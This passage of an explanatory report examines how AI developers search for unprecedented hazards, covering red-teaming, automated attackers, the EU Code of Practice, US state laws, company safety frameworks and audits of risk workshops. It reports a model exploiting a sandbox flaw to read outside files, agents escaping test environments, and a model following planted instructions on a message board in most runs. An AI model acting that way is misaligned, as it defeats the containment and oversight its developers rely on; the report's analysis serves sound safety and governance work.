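Testers' access to the model matters as much as their expertise. Testers who use an early version without safeguards can see behaviour that the safeguards would later hide, which suits open-ended testing, but their findings may be out of date by launch. Testers who use the finished product see what customers will see, but may be too late to prevent harm. Developers can offer both kinds of access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company ran most evaluations itself but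 gave outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

Anthropic adds that the outsiders' input contributes to its risk assessments and launch decisions. That is the right claim to make, but Anthropic doesn't name a decision, so an auditor would need to ask for one. The card does report one outside finding, in which a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment where it was running, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. This may well be right about the files, but the severity of one incident is a poor guide to how severe others of its kind could be, because a model that reads only a few harmless files has still left an environment that was supposed to contain it.

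Campos and colleagues also propose that developers promise not to interfere with or suppress what outside testers find. They suggest examining findings in stages, using the fishbone method early on to look for causes and analyzing findings more fully if they prove serious. Staged review saves effort, but reviewers can miss serious findings at the first stage if they judge each one by the harm it did in the test. Reviewers using that standard would have dismissed the printed timetable.

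### The "security theater" debate

In the best-known criticism of red-teaming, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six public cases and 104 research papers. They concluded that red-teaming could be valuable, but that presenting it as an answer to every possible risk verged on "security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without making them much safer.

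Their evidence came mainly from the six cases. Testers found problematic behaviour every time, but no developer decided against releasing its model. Developers published examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the cases, and there was no standard for reporting fixes, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether a problem had been fixed. Feffer and colleagues were also concerned that a company's own staff may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicting interests, while outsiders may recommend it but lack the power to make it happen.

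Red-teaming isn't just for show if the company fixes the problems it finds before releasing the model. Feffer and colleagues also accept that six public cases can't represent the whole industry. A less famous finding is more worrying for anyone searching for new hazards. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of risk because it was easy to produce harmful output there. Recruits from the general public typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, whereas two of the companies described testing for six or seven months before release. A short session that rewards testers for producing harmful output can therefore yield many findings about a single hazard.

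The same paper also contains some of the best evidence for red-teaming, which in all six cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, acknowledges healthy scepticism about the practice and responds with case studies in which testers imitated real attacks on whole products and not just on models. These can show that experienced testers find real weaknesses, but a company's own case studies are not independent evidence of how often the findings change a decision. Ahmad and colleagues, who thank Feffer for his advice, agree that red-teaming is no cure-all. They say it needs thresholds set from outside the company and someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming "performative" if the findings are not tracked, fixed and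 rechecked.

Disclosure has improved since 2024. The system cards of September 2026 are long and include some unflattering results. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI amended it to stress that seeing no failures in a test does not show that the model will be reliable elsewhere. There are also signs that evidence about model behaviour can change what companies do. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new safeguards. But Anthropic attributed its change to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, and OpenAI had begun tightening its controls after the attack on Hugging Face. These reactions to past events do not show that companies would respond in the same way to a red-teamer's warning about something that has not yet happened.

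### Automated red-teaming

Developers now use AI models to attack other models, which is much faster than relying on people. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes OpenAI's aims for an automated attacker, which should work against models it has not encountered before, vary its style of attack, and use only the means available to a real attacker. It targets prompt injection and breaches of content policy, both of which are listed risks, and the approach seems to work well against prompt injection. OpenAI trained Astra against such attacks and reports that Astra's average success rate in resisting hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79% on OpenAI's own automated test.

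It is harder to tell whether an automated attacker can find a new category of hazard, because researchers usually measure success by categories they chose in advance. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), an automated tester for AI agents, covered all nine of its risk categories and all 12 of its attack strategies within its first 500 successful attacks. That is thorough, but the score could not have recorded a tenth category however long the tester ran. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage across six categories and also scores novelty by distance from known examples and published test patterns. The novelty score is closer to what a search for new hazards needs, although a new attack may still lead to a kind of harm that is already known.

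*AutoPI* (2026) points out that a search rewarded only for success keeps returning to whatever has already worked, much like the testers with 30 minutes. It also explains that if robustness is measured by the type of attack a system handles worst, testing only some types can overstate robustness but never understate it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model resists 99% of one type of attack, 96% of another and 60% of a third. A company that tests only the first two will report a worst score of 96% when the true figure is 60%. Google DeepMind tries to avoid missing types of attack by rewarding its automated attacker for fundamentally different techniques rather than new wordings. This should produce more ways of causing the chosen harm, but a person still has to choose which harm to test.

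A small experiment suggests a trade-off between the number of findings and their variety. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), the most productive single attacker reported 26 problems in three minutes. Five were real, all of one type. Three simpler attackers, which ran for a minute each, together reported seven problems. Three were real, and they covered two types. With so few real attacks, the difference could be luck, although it agrees with the argument in *AutoPI*. The single attacker also produced 21 false alarms, which someone has to sort through.

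So there is good evidence that automated red-teaming finds variants of known problems, but very little about whether it finds new kinds of hazard. A developer could learn more by keeping the outputs that fit none of its categories and paying someone to read a sample. Someone would still have to work out what hazard each finding reveals. An automated attacker trying to print a page might well have discovered the trick with the shared notebook, but it would have recorded a successful attack on the printer rather than a new kind of hazard.

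### Hazards that testers cannot reach

The model, tools and time available to testers limit what they can find. Ahmad and colleagues warn that models and products change after testing, so a result can go out of date, whether or not testers found a problem. They also expect testers to need more knowledge as models improve, because only experts can judge whether an expert-level answer is dangerous.

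Some hazards need conditions that no test provides. A tester working with one agent for an afternoon could not reproduce the shared mistake from the invented pre-mortem, which required hundreds of agents. The retraining hazard that one of the three experts raised would take months to develop. Testers could get closer to both by working with a small group of agents over several weeks and continuing after launch as the number grows, but a hazard that appears only at full scale will still not appear until the agents are already at work.

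Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has been developing tests of communication between agents. In one of them, an agent with a browsing task can reach a simulated message board that already contains instructions to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27%, and OpenAI did not observe it following them. This is a worthwhile test of a risk that is now listed, but because the testers wrote the board themselves, it cannot show what a thousand agents would write to one another. OpenAI also says that none of its measurements yet cover agents that work for the same user and communicate with one another, although its staff had noticed this behaviour in internal testing.

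Feffer and colleagues recommend that reports name the significant risks that testers knowingly left unexamined. For the invented developer, that list would include the shared mistake and the effects of retraining. Without it, whoever maintains the register could lower the rating of either hazard because testers reported no findings about it, even though nobody had tested for it.

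## What laws, standards and company frameworks require

If the hypothetical developer had held no pre-mortem, workshop or expert panel before deploying its research agents, an auditor might think it careless, but could report a failure only if the company had not met a specific audit criterion. As of December 2026, such criteria exist in the European Union, several American states and companies' own policies. Most of them require a company to look for risks but let it decide how.

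### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which come with highly capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. A voluntary Code, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which is a strong reason to sign. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic supported the Code when it came out, and Meta said it would not sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but an auditor could not hold it to the Code's wording.

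Six measures in the safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, relate to the search for hazards. The last column of the table is an interpretation of their wording and is not based on any ruling.

| Measure | What the company must do | What it may choose | A clear breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | List possible risks under five broad types, analyse them, and add four specified risks | How to think of risks under each type | Assessing only the four specified risks |
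| 2.2 | Write scenarios for every risk it has identified | How many, and in how much detail, within what is "appropriate" | An identified risk with no scenario |
| 3.1 | Gather information that is not tied to one model | Whether to use forecasts, expert panels, lay consultation or other methods | Relying only on tests of its own model |
| 3.2 | Evaluate the model, with some open-ended testing | Whether to use red-teaming, simulations or other methods | Using only tests with preset questions and pass marks |
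| 7.3 | Describe its identification process in a report to the AI Office | How to present the description | Listing the risks without saying how it arrived at them |
| 10.1 | Keep track of its processes and key decisions | Where to keep the information | Having nothing to show how it identified risks |

Under the Code's glossary, whatever follows the word "including" is a minimum. Measure 3.2 says that evaluations will "include open-ended testing", so signatories must do it. Measure 3.1 introduces its list with "methods such as" and joins the items with "and/or", so signatories can skip expert panels and forecasts if they gather enough information in other ways. Red-teaming is only an example of how to evaluate a model, and none of the six measures mentions pre-mortems or horizon scans.

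The five types of risk in Measure 2.1 are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These categories are broad enough to cover almost any serious hazard, though starting from a list has the weaknesses of any published taxonomy. The four specified risks are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company also has to consider incidents, near misses and possible sources of risk. An appendix gives examples of these sources, including AI models colluding with one another. Anyone who read that appendix carefully in 2025 had a reason to ask what a group of agents might do, a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

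But Measure 2.1 doesn't specify who should take part, how long they should spend or how they should identify risks. If two employees spent an afternoon writing something under each of the five headings, an auditor would struggle to prove a breach. The preamble adds that companies should extrapolate from research trends and from how fast people are adopting AI when they identify risks, which encourages them to look ahead but doesn't give them a method.

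Under Measure 2.2 of the Code, a company writes a scenario for each risk it has already identified, whereas a scenario workshop uses scenarios to find risks. A company can therefore comply with Measure 2.2 without finding any new hazards. It could hold a workshop earlier, as part of Measure 2.1, but the Code doesn't require it to.

Open-ended testing has a similar limit, because Measure 3.2 calls for it mainly to improve the company's understanding of a risk already on the list, although testers should also look for unexpected behaviour. Suppose testers examining cyberattacks notice that agents use one another's permissions, as in the invented printer example. Measure 2.1 obliges the company to consider relevant information about the model, so the finding should reach the next version of the list. But someone has to recognise that the finding is relevant, and the Code does not assign that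 job to anyone.

Measure 10.1 requires companies to keep some documents for at least ten years after a model's release, but it is unclear whether this includes records of risk identification. The ten-year rule applies to the measure's first list, which covers the model's architecture, its integration into other systems, the evaluations and the safety mitigations. Risk identification falls under the second list, which covers "processes, measures, and key decisions" in risk assessment.

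The company may also wait to compile the second set of information until the AI Office asks for it. That saves work, but an account of the pre-mortem in the invented example, compiled two years later, would be much weaker evidence than the twelve handwritten sheets. The measure also doesn't define a "key" decision. Dropping one of the 38 ideas might well not count, and Measure 7.3 doesn't expressly require companies to include rejected risks either. The public will usually learn even less because, as CSET notes, companies have to publish summaries of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

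### Enforcement so far

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act, which include assessing that risk.

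In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists that the August questions had covered testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models after release. All the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* (2026).

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment since the incidents.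 That question is the closest to hazard identification, and a good answer would say which hazards the companies had added to their registers and how they now look for others.

Press reports differ on how far the Commission has gone. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) described the AI Office in October as investigating the two companies, but in November Virkkunen was still calling investigations a possible next step after requests for information. In October the Commission had not found any breach or imposed any sanction, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

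Hardwareluxx also reports a dispute about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions, so some experts think it does not apply. A Commission official argued that it can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The dispute matters because an unprecedented hazard may well first appear in a company's own tests. Signatories to the Code have committed to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. A governance auditor can hold them to that commitment even if a court decides that the Commission cannot fine them.

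### International standards

ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, sets out principles and a process that any organisation can follow. IEC 31010, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, describes techniques for each stage of the process and helps organisations choose among them. Ziosi and colleagues cite IEC 31010 for the guideword method (HAZOP), the fishbone method, and two others that are easier to apply to an unfamiliar system.

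In the structured what-if technique, a team combines "what if" questions with guidewords such as "timing" and "amount". Applying "timing" to the invented research agents, someone might ask what would happen if the agents finished a month of experiments over a weekend, before anyone had read the first result. In failure mode and effects analysis, the team divides a system into elements and asks how each could fail and what would follow. This suits the agents' shared notebook better than their behaviour as a group, which does not belong to any single element.

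IEC 31010 also covers scenario analysis, in which organisations can extrapolate past trends for the near future and write imaginary but credible scenarios for the longer term. The imaginary scenarios are more likely to include an unprecedented hazard, because such a hazard doesn't appear in past trends.

The organisation decides which of these techniques to use, so a company that says its process "aligns with ISO 31000" has given an auditor almost nothing to check. If its policy requires a team to carry out a what-if analysis before every deployment, the auditor can ask for the guidewords, the answers and the changes to the register. Ziosi and colleagues find that the more specialised AI standards mostly address AI built for narrow purposes and largely predate general-purpose systems, so they don't fill the gap.

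### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, summarises their subjects as transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies for managing severe risks from their models.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework, which must also cover models they use only internally. As enacted in 2025, it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping someone create a biological weapon or evading the developer's control. The developer has to explain how it decides whether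 a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk, but SB 53 does not name a technique for finding new hazards. A developer could argue that a hazard nobody had described was not foreseeable.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise relies on a framework that the developer writes. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. If those auditors compare a company's conduct with its own framework, they can test whether it looked for new hazards only if the framework commits it to doing so.

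SB 53 may discourage developers from committing to specific techniques. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises a pre-mortem before every deployment and forgets one is in a worse legal position than a company that never promised any.

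Congress could still change what states may require. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), no federal statute yet overrides state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed making the bill a minimum standard, so that more protective state laws would survive. She had not yet released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Until she does, it is hard to predict how the bill would affect the Illinois audits.

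### What companies have promised

Many rules refer back to companies' own frameworks, so much of what they require depends on what those frameworks say. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' risk management, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. It scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment.

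The median score on risk identification was 16%. OpenAI scored highest, at 32%, and Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored lowest, at 7%. Any of the twelve companies could have scored 47% by copying the best commitment among them on each criterion.

Every company scored between 0% and 10% on novel risks, so there was little for them to borrow in this area. A score of 10% means that the framework barely acknowledges the subject. Amazon and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, suggested that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve described a process for discovering kinds of risk that it had not already listed. Nor did any firmly commit to using red-team findings in its models of how harm could occur, the step that turned a printed timetable into a register entry in the invented example.

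Some companies' rules for choosing risks also make it harder to include unprecedented hazards. Cohere left out risks from autonomous and self-replicating AI, partly because the research on them lacked mature methods. OpenAI and Meta listed plausibility and measurability among their criteria for including a risk. Such rules keep a company from pursuing every far-fetched risk, but a hazard that has never occurred will usually have little research on it and no agreed measure. A company could sensibly use these rules to decide which hazards to monitor closely, as long as it still records the hazards that fail them.

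SaferAI scored companies' published commitments, not their practice, so a score can understate or overstate what a company does. Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the researchers did not know whether it had continued and scored only the framework. xAI's framework had promised to share evaluation results, but the company released its model Grok 4 without a model card. The researchers also checked only whether a commitment existed, not whether it was any good, so a company could score well by promising an ineffective exercise.

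SaferAI is not fully independent either. It took its criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and Campos also co-wrote the study. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. These connections might explain why one company ranks above another, but they would not easily explain why all twelve scored so badly on novel risks, where G42 itself scored no higher than 10%.

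The study dates from December 2025, and some of the frameworks have changed since. It assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The scores therefore cannot show whether current policies do better. An auditor examining a decision has to read the version of the policy that applied on the day the decision was made.

The verbs in a company's commitments are a good place to start. SaferAI marked companies down for discretionary wording, such as Google DeepMind's statement that something "may be updated if deemed necessary". Suppose a company wrote, "We may consider emerging risks as appropriate." No auditor could ever find a breach of that. Suppose it instead wrote, "Before deploying cooperating agents, staff from outside the project will hold a session to look for hazards missing from the register, and the risk office will record its decision on each." That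 commitment has at least three parts that the company could fail to carry out, and an auditor could find each failure.

### Whether rules should name techniques

Regulators could remove much of this uncertainty by naming the techniques that companies have to use. If a law required a pre-mortem before every major deployment, an auditor could establish within an hour whether one had taken place. Auditors could compare companies more easily, and employees would not have to persuade a manager that the session was worth half a day. The present arrangement depends heavily on trust. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. Their examples are computing power and test results,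 but the point applies at least as strongly to a search for hazards, which leaves fewer traces.

However, the evidence for any one technique is too weak on its own to support a mandate. Even the torpedo experiment involved only about twenty teams. Requiring every company to use the same technique would also leave them with much the same blind spots. Laws also change slowly. A rule written in 2024 would probably have required tests of single models, and companies would have spent the next two years perfecting those tests while their agents learned to work in groups.

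Legally requiring pre-mortems could also encourage box-ticking. A company that held one only for show would still have proof of compliance, and might be less likely to hold a real one because it had already met the requirement.

The Code's preamble says that if companies can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient means, others should consider adopting those means. This is a reasonable test for filters that block dangerous requests, because someone can measure how many requests each filter stops. But unprecedented hazards have no outcomes to compare, so a company that chooses its own technique for identifying them can defend that choice only by explaining its reasoning.

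The rules for earthquake studies at nuclear plants suggest a possible compromise between the two positions, since they fix the procedure but let the team choose the models. A rule for AI developers could similarly require at least one technique that does not depend on past cases, and let each company choose it. The company would have to record its choice and reasons before the session and keep the session record afterwards. Measure 10.1 already requires some of this, because a company that relies on a particular best practice or a more innovative method has to keep its justification for choosing it.

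How well this would work depends mostly on the auditors. An experienced auditor can tell whether a company chose a workshop over a pre-mortem for a good reason or for convenience, but an inexperienced one may accept whatever the company writes. Inexperienced auditors would be more useful under a rule that names a technique, since anyone can see when a required session is missing. The Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, so few people will have much practice before then. Until they do, it would make sense to name a default technique and let companies replace it if they explain why. The hypothetical developer could then skip the pre-mortem, but would have to record its alternative before the launch.

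## The difference between using a technique and performing it

A developer that has promised to hold a pre-mortem before each deployment can keep the promise without finding any hazards or acting on them.

### Three claims about a session

A company that says it "used" a pre-mortem could be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the session took place. A stronger claim is that someone able to act on the session's ideas read them and decided what to do about each. The strongest is that the ideas changed the register or a decision.

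Each claim can be true without the next. In the invented pre-mortem, twelve people produce 38 ideas. If the leader saves the list in a folder that nobody opens, the session took place but nobody considered its output. If the risk office instead reviews all 38 ideas and concludes that the register already covers them, it has considered the output, but the session has made no difference.

The strongest claim, that the session caused changes in the register, is also the hardest to check, because an auditor can compare the register before and after the session but can't see what it would have contained without the session.

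### Kinds of use

Social scientists had the same difficulty when they tried to find out whether governments used their research. Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, described seven models of use, according to AcaWiki's summary of the article. Researchers often group such uses into three kinds. Use is instrumental when people act directly on a finding, conceptual when the finding changes how they understand a problem, and symbolic when they cite research to justify a position or deflect criticism.

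The invented pre-mortem could lead to all three kinds of use. The developer might start checking its agents' combined activity because of the divided experiment (instrumental). Its engineers might stop treating agreement between agents as independent confirmation (conceptual). Its managers might mention the session to a regulator to defend a launch they had already decided on (symbolic). Symbolic use doesn't show that a session was empty, since a company can boast about a session that also changed its plans.

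Weiss thought direct, instrumental use was rare because it requires many conditions. Someone must face a well-defined decision and have the authority to make it, and the findings must be clear, arrive while that person is deciding, and not conflict with strong political interests. *Exploratory Research in Public Social Service Agencies* cites a 1983 study in which only 25% of mental health directors who used research said it had influenced decisions about changing programmes. The figure is self-reported, but it fits Weiss's view. Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career connecting research with policy, thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use.

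Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the usual picture of research use, in which one decision-maker starts with a question, searches for information, weighs it and applies it. An auditor who accepts as evidence only ideas that led directly to a register entry relies on much the same picture, and will overlook sessions that changed how people think.

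Conceptual use is a problem to count because a company can claim it for any session, and nobody can easily disprove that a workshop "raised awareness". Weiss also recognised that ideas which spread in this general way can be wrong. If staff leave a workshop convinced that hackers are the only serious danger, the workshop has influenced them, but they may now be slower to notice a problem with their own agents. An auditor therefore needs evidence of a particular occasion when someone understood something differently, and even that would only show that the workshop had an influence, not that it helped.

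### Procedures detached from the work

Companies also have reasons to hold sessions whose results nobody uses. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that society comes to regard certain procedures as the mark of a responsible organisation. Adopting them earns an organisation trust and support whether or not they work, and it looks negligent without them. But the procedures are general, while the work varies from case to case, so enforcing them strictly would cause conflict and reveal how badly they fit. Organisations therefore keep the procedures but let the work go on separately, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

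One of their examples is a company that employs economists to produce forecasts. The forecasts reassure investors even if nobody reads, understands or believes them, and if a plan fails, managers can cite them as proof that they acted prudently. A risk register can serve the same purpose. The risk office holds its workshops and the engineers deploy their agents. Both groups may do their jobs conscientiously without sharing any ideas with each other.

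Meyer and Rowan insist that this need not involve fraud. People in such organisations assume, often correctly, that their colleagues are acting in good faith. Staff can therefore sincerely tell an auditor that a workshop was valuable when it had no effect. Accrediting agencies, boards and governments also tend to accept credentials at face value, because close inspection would disturb an arrangement that suits everyone. An auditor who takes an attendance list as proof of a search for hazards is doing the same.

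The argument rests on illustrations, mostly from schools, hospitals and businesses, and Meyer and Rowan left the testing to later research. They also took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall, since good faith may serve an organisation better in the long run than constant checking. An auditor can use their theory as a reason to be suspicious of hazard workshops in general, but not to determine whether a particular workshop was held only for show.

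### Rituals of verification

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, applied similar ideas to auditing itself in his 1997 book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. He thinks theories like Meyer and Rowan's explain why organisations adopt doubtful practices but not how those practices take hold. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), he explains how they do so with the audit trail, the chain of records that lets someone check a claim. Organisations design reports and control systems for outsiders to inspect. Employees who keep producing these records come to treat them as the facts of performance, even when they know how much the records leave out, and they start keeping similar records elsewhere.

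The same could happen to a search for hazards. If auditors ask for numbered lists of ideas, companies may prefer whichever technique produces the neatest list. A two-hour argument that changed the launch plan would look worse on paper than a workshop that produced a tidy list of 38 ideas and had no effect. The American defence officials who avoided putting their pre-mortems in writing would probably fail this kind of audit, however much they learned.

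Power's model is a theory. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) acknowledges that he developed it partly because critics had asked what mechanism made auditing spread. He also qualifies his criticism by noting that recording something can make an organisation take it seriously. His example is the cost of patient care, which was only an economists' idea until accountants began to measure it and hospitals could act on it. A register with a column for rejected ideas might similarly start arguments about rejections that would otherwise go unnoticed. Auditors can't avoid influencing what companies record, so they should ask for records that are useful to the people searching for hazards.

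### A risk workshop that lost a known hazard

Accidents provide more direct evidence. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) examined safety activities that made people more confident than the knowledge gained could justify. They found examples before four major accidents, and one example concerned a risk register.

In February 2009 the Australian government announced that it would pay for insulation in private homes. That month, representatives of the insulation industry told officials about deaths in New Zealand involving the installation of foil insulation. The programme office held two risk workshops in March and finished its risk register on 9 April. Officials had discussed training and safety at work before the workshops, but the register included neither topic. Four installers died between October 2009 and February 2010, two of them electrocuted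 while fixing foil with metal staples.

The consultants who helped with the register later told an inquiry that they had only run the process and that the department had identified the risks. The department's officials said they had hired the consultants as the experts. Each side had apparently relied on the other to know about the hazards. The workshops took place, people considered the output, and it clearly shaped the register, but the government ended up with a poorer account of the danger than it started with.

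Rae and Alexander chose only cases that ended in disaster, so they can't say how often safety work is empty or whether empty work is less common in organisations without accidents. They also relied on official inquiries, which had the benefit of hindsight. None of their cases involves AI, but the cases show that competent people can go through a whole risk process in earnest and miss a hazard that someone has already described to them.

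### Five cases

The following invented cases all concern the same developer. In each, an auditor has to decide whether the developer used the technique or only performed it.

Suppose twelve people look hard for missing hazards, and everything they think of is already in the register. Rae and Alexander define a blind activity inconsistently, so it is unclear whether this session would count as one. In one place they call an activity blind if it was supposed to provide information about safety and nobody's beliefs changed, which would include this session. Elsewhere they call it blind if it was unable to change beliefs, which would not.

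A genuine session is better than a staged one because it could have found something, so a company has some reason for confidence if it finds nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company's hazard register lacks a hazard of the kind a good session could find, and that a genuine session would find a missing hazard half the time. If a genuine session finds nothing, the chance that the register lacks such a hazard falls to about 33%. If the organisers staged the session so that it couldn't find anything, the chance stays at 50%, even if the managers feel reassured.

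**The risk office rejects an idea and records a good reason.** A participant writes that the agents might damage laboratory equipment. The risk office replies that all the experiments in this deployment run on computers and that the agents control no laboratory equipment. The idea is not added to the register, but the session still served its purpose. The reason is specific enough for someone to check, and the company can see from it that it should reconsider the idea if it ever connects the agents to a laboratory.

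**Someone drafts an entry first and attributes it to a workshop afterwards.** A manager writes an entry on Monday, holds a workshop on Wednesday and records the workshop as the source. The register gains an entry, but it would have gained the same one whatever the participants had said. If they had discussed the draft and agreed with it, the manager could honestly have recorded that they reviewed it. This entry is no evidence that the company used the technique, but the false source doesn't prove that the whole workshop was for show, since other ideas may have come from it.

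Suppose a workshop produces 24 headings that match a well-known published taxonomy, and the register gains six entries. These may close real local gaps, but one employee could have closed them by reading the taxonomy. Whether the participants used the technique depends on how they arrived at the headings. If they began with blank sheets and happened to reach familiar categories, they used it and got a disappointing result. If the facilitator handed out the taxonomy and left out any idea that didn't fit a heading, they improved the register but only performed the technique, because the workshop could not have added an unprecedented hazard of a new kind.

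**A session adds no entry to the register but changes how staff later read a warning.** The participants discuss the shared mistake, in which agents all rely on the same wrong note. The register already has an entry on errors spreading between agents, so nobody changes it. Three months later, an engineer sees four hundred agents agree on a surprising result, remembers the discussion and checks where they got it before letting anyone rely on it. OpenAI's experience with its agents' message board suggests that this kind of use can matter a lot.

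Auditors therefore can't tell whether a technique was used from changes in the register alone. The first, second and fifth sessions all did useful work without changing the register, but it did change after the manager's workshop and after the workshop that copied a list.

### Could the session have changed anything?

A better test is whether the session could have changed the register or a decision. An auditor can imagine that a participant had described a serious hazard that nobody in charge expected or wanted to hear about. The company used the technique if that hazard could realistically have entered the register or influenced a decision, and only performed it if the company would have carried on in the same way whatever anyone said.

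An auditor can't rerun a meeting with a different idea to see what would have happened, and a company can always say that it would have listened. But whether an idea had a route depends on arrangements that existed at the time. Three of these arrangements are fairly easy to observe, and the accidents Rae and Alexander describe show what can happen when each is missing.

The session has to come before the decision it is meant to inform. Before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, a laboratory tested the cement for the well four times. The first three tests found the mixture unstable, but people blamed the tests. The laboratory finished the fourth only after the crew had used the cement, so its result could not have affected the decision to use it. An auditor has to ask which decision a session was meant to inform, because a pre-mortem held after a launch can't affect the launch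 but could still affect a later expansion. People also need enough time to respond to the findings. Rae and Alexander suggest that people who have no time or money to fix problems put their effort into supporting what they already believe.

Someone who receives the ideas also needs the authority to add them to the hazard register. In 2003, while the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit, photographs showed that debris had struck its wing. A team of engineers assessed the damage and asked for better images, but nobody passed the request on. The team had little direct contact with the managers who made the decisions and had said before the analysis began that the strike was not a safety issue. The shuttle broke up on its return. At an AI developer, somebody other than the head of the project should be able to add a hazard to the register, though the developer doesn't have to let every workshop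 stop a launch.

Finally, the company has to give reasons when it rejects ideas. On an earlier shuttle flight, a piece of foam came loose and caused the largest area of tile damage up to that time. NASA closed the matter as an "accepted risk", apparently in a single line of a hazard log, and later reviews relied on that line. Nobody could test it the way they could test a claim that the agents don't control laboratory equipment. Giving a reason forces the person who rejects an idea to engage with it, and lets others object if the reason is wrong.

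These conditions are better at exposing a ritual than at proving genuine use. A session held after the only decision it was meant to inform can't have changed that decision. But a company could schedule a session early, give the risk office the power to add entries, and still reject every awkward idea with a plausible one-sentence reason. The conditions also don't show whether participants felt free to speak or whether the right people attended.

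A company's record over several sessions helps show whether it is using a technique or only performing it. Rae and Alexander propose asking how often safety activities lead to significant changes in design or operations. If genuine sessions led to a change half the time, independently of one another, eight in a row would produce no change only about once in 256 runs. A company with a mature register and a stable product might have a good explanation for such a run, but a developer that deploys a new kind of agent every few months would find it much harder to explain.

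## Tracing ideas into and out of the register

An auditor can tell from a company's arrangements whether a session could have changed the risk register. To learn whether it did, the auditor has to trace particular ideas, either from a register entry back to its source or from what people wrote in the session forward to what was done with it.

Accountants check a company's books in both directions. They follow payments from the ledger back to invoices to test whether the payments were genuine. This can't reveal invoices that were never recorded, so they also follow invoices forward to the ledger to see whether any are missing.

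### Backward and forward

The backward test checks whether an entry came from the source the register gives for it. Suppose the invented developer's register says that its entry on divided experiments came from the pre-mortem. The auditor looks for a pre-mortem sheet that describes the hazard, then opens the last version of the register from before the session and confirms that the entry was not in it. The second step is needed because a manager might credit an entry to a workshop held after the entry was drafted. The workshop's notes may still mention the hazard, so only the earlier version of the register shows that the entry came first.

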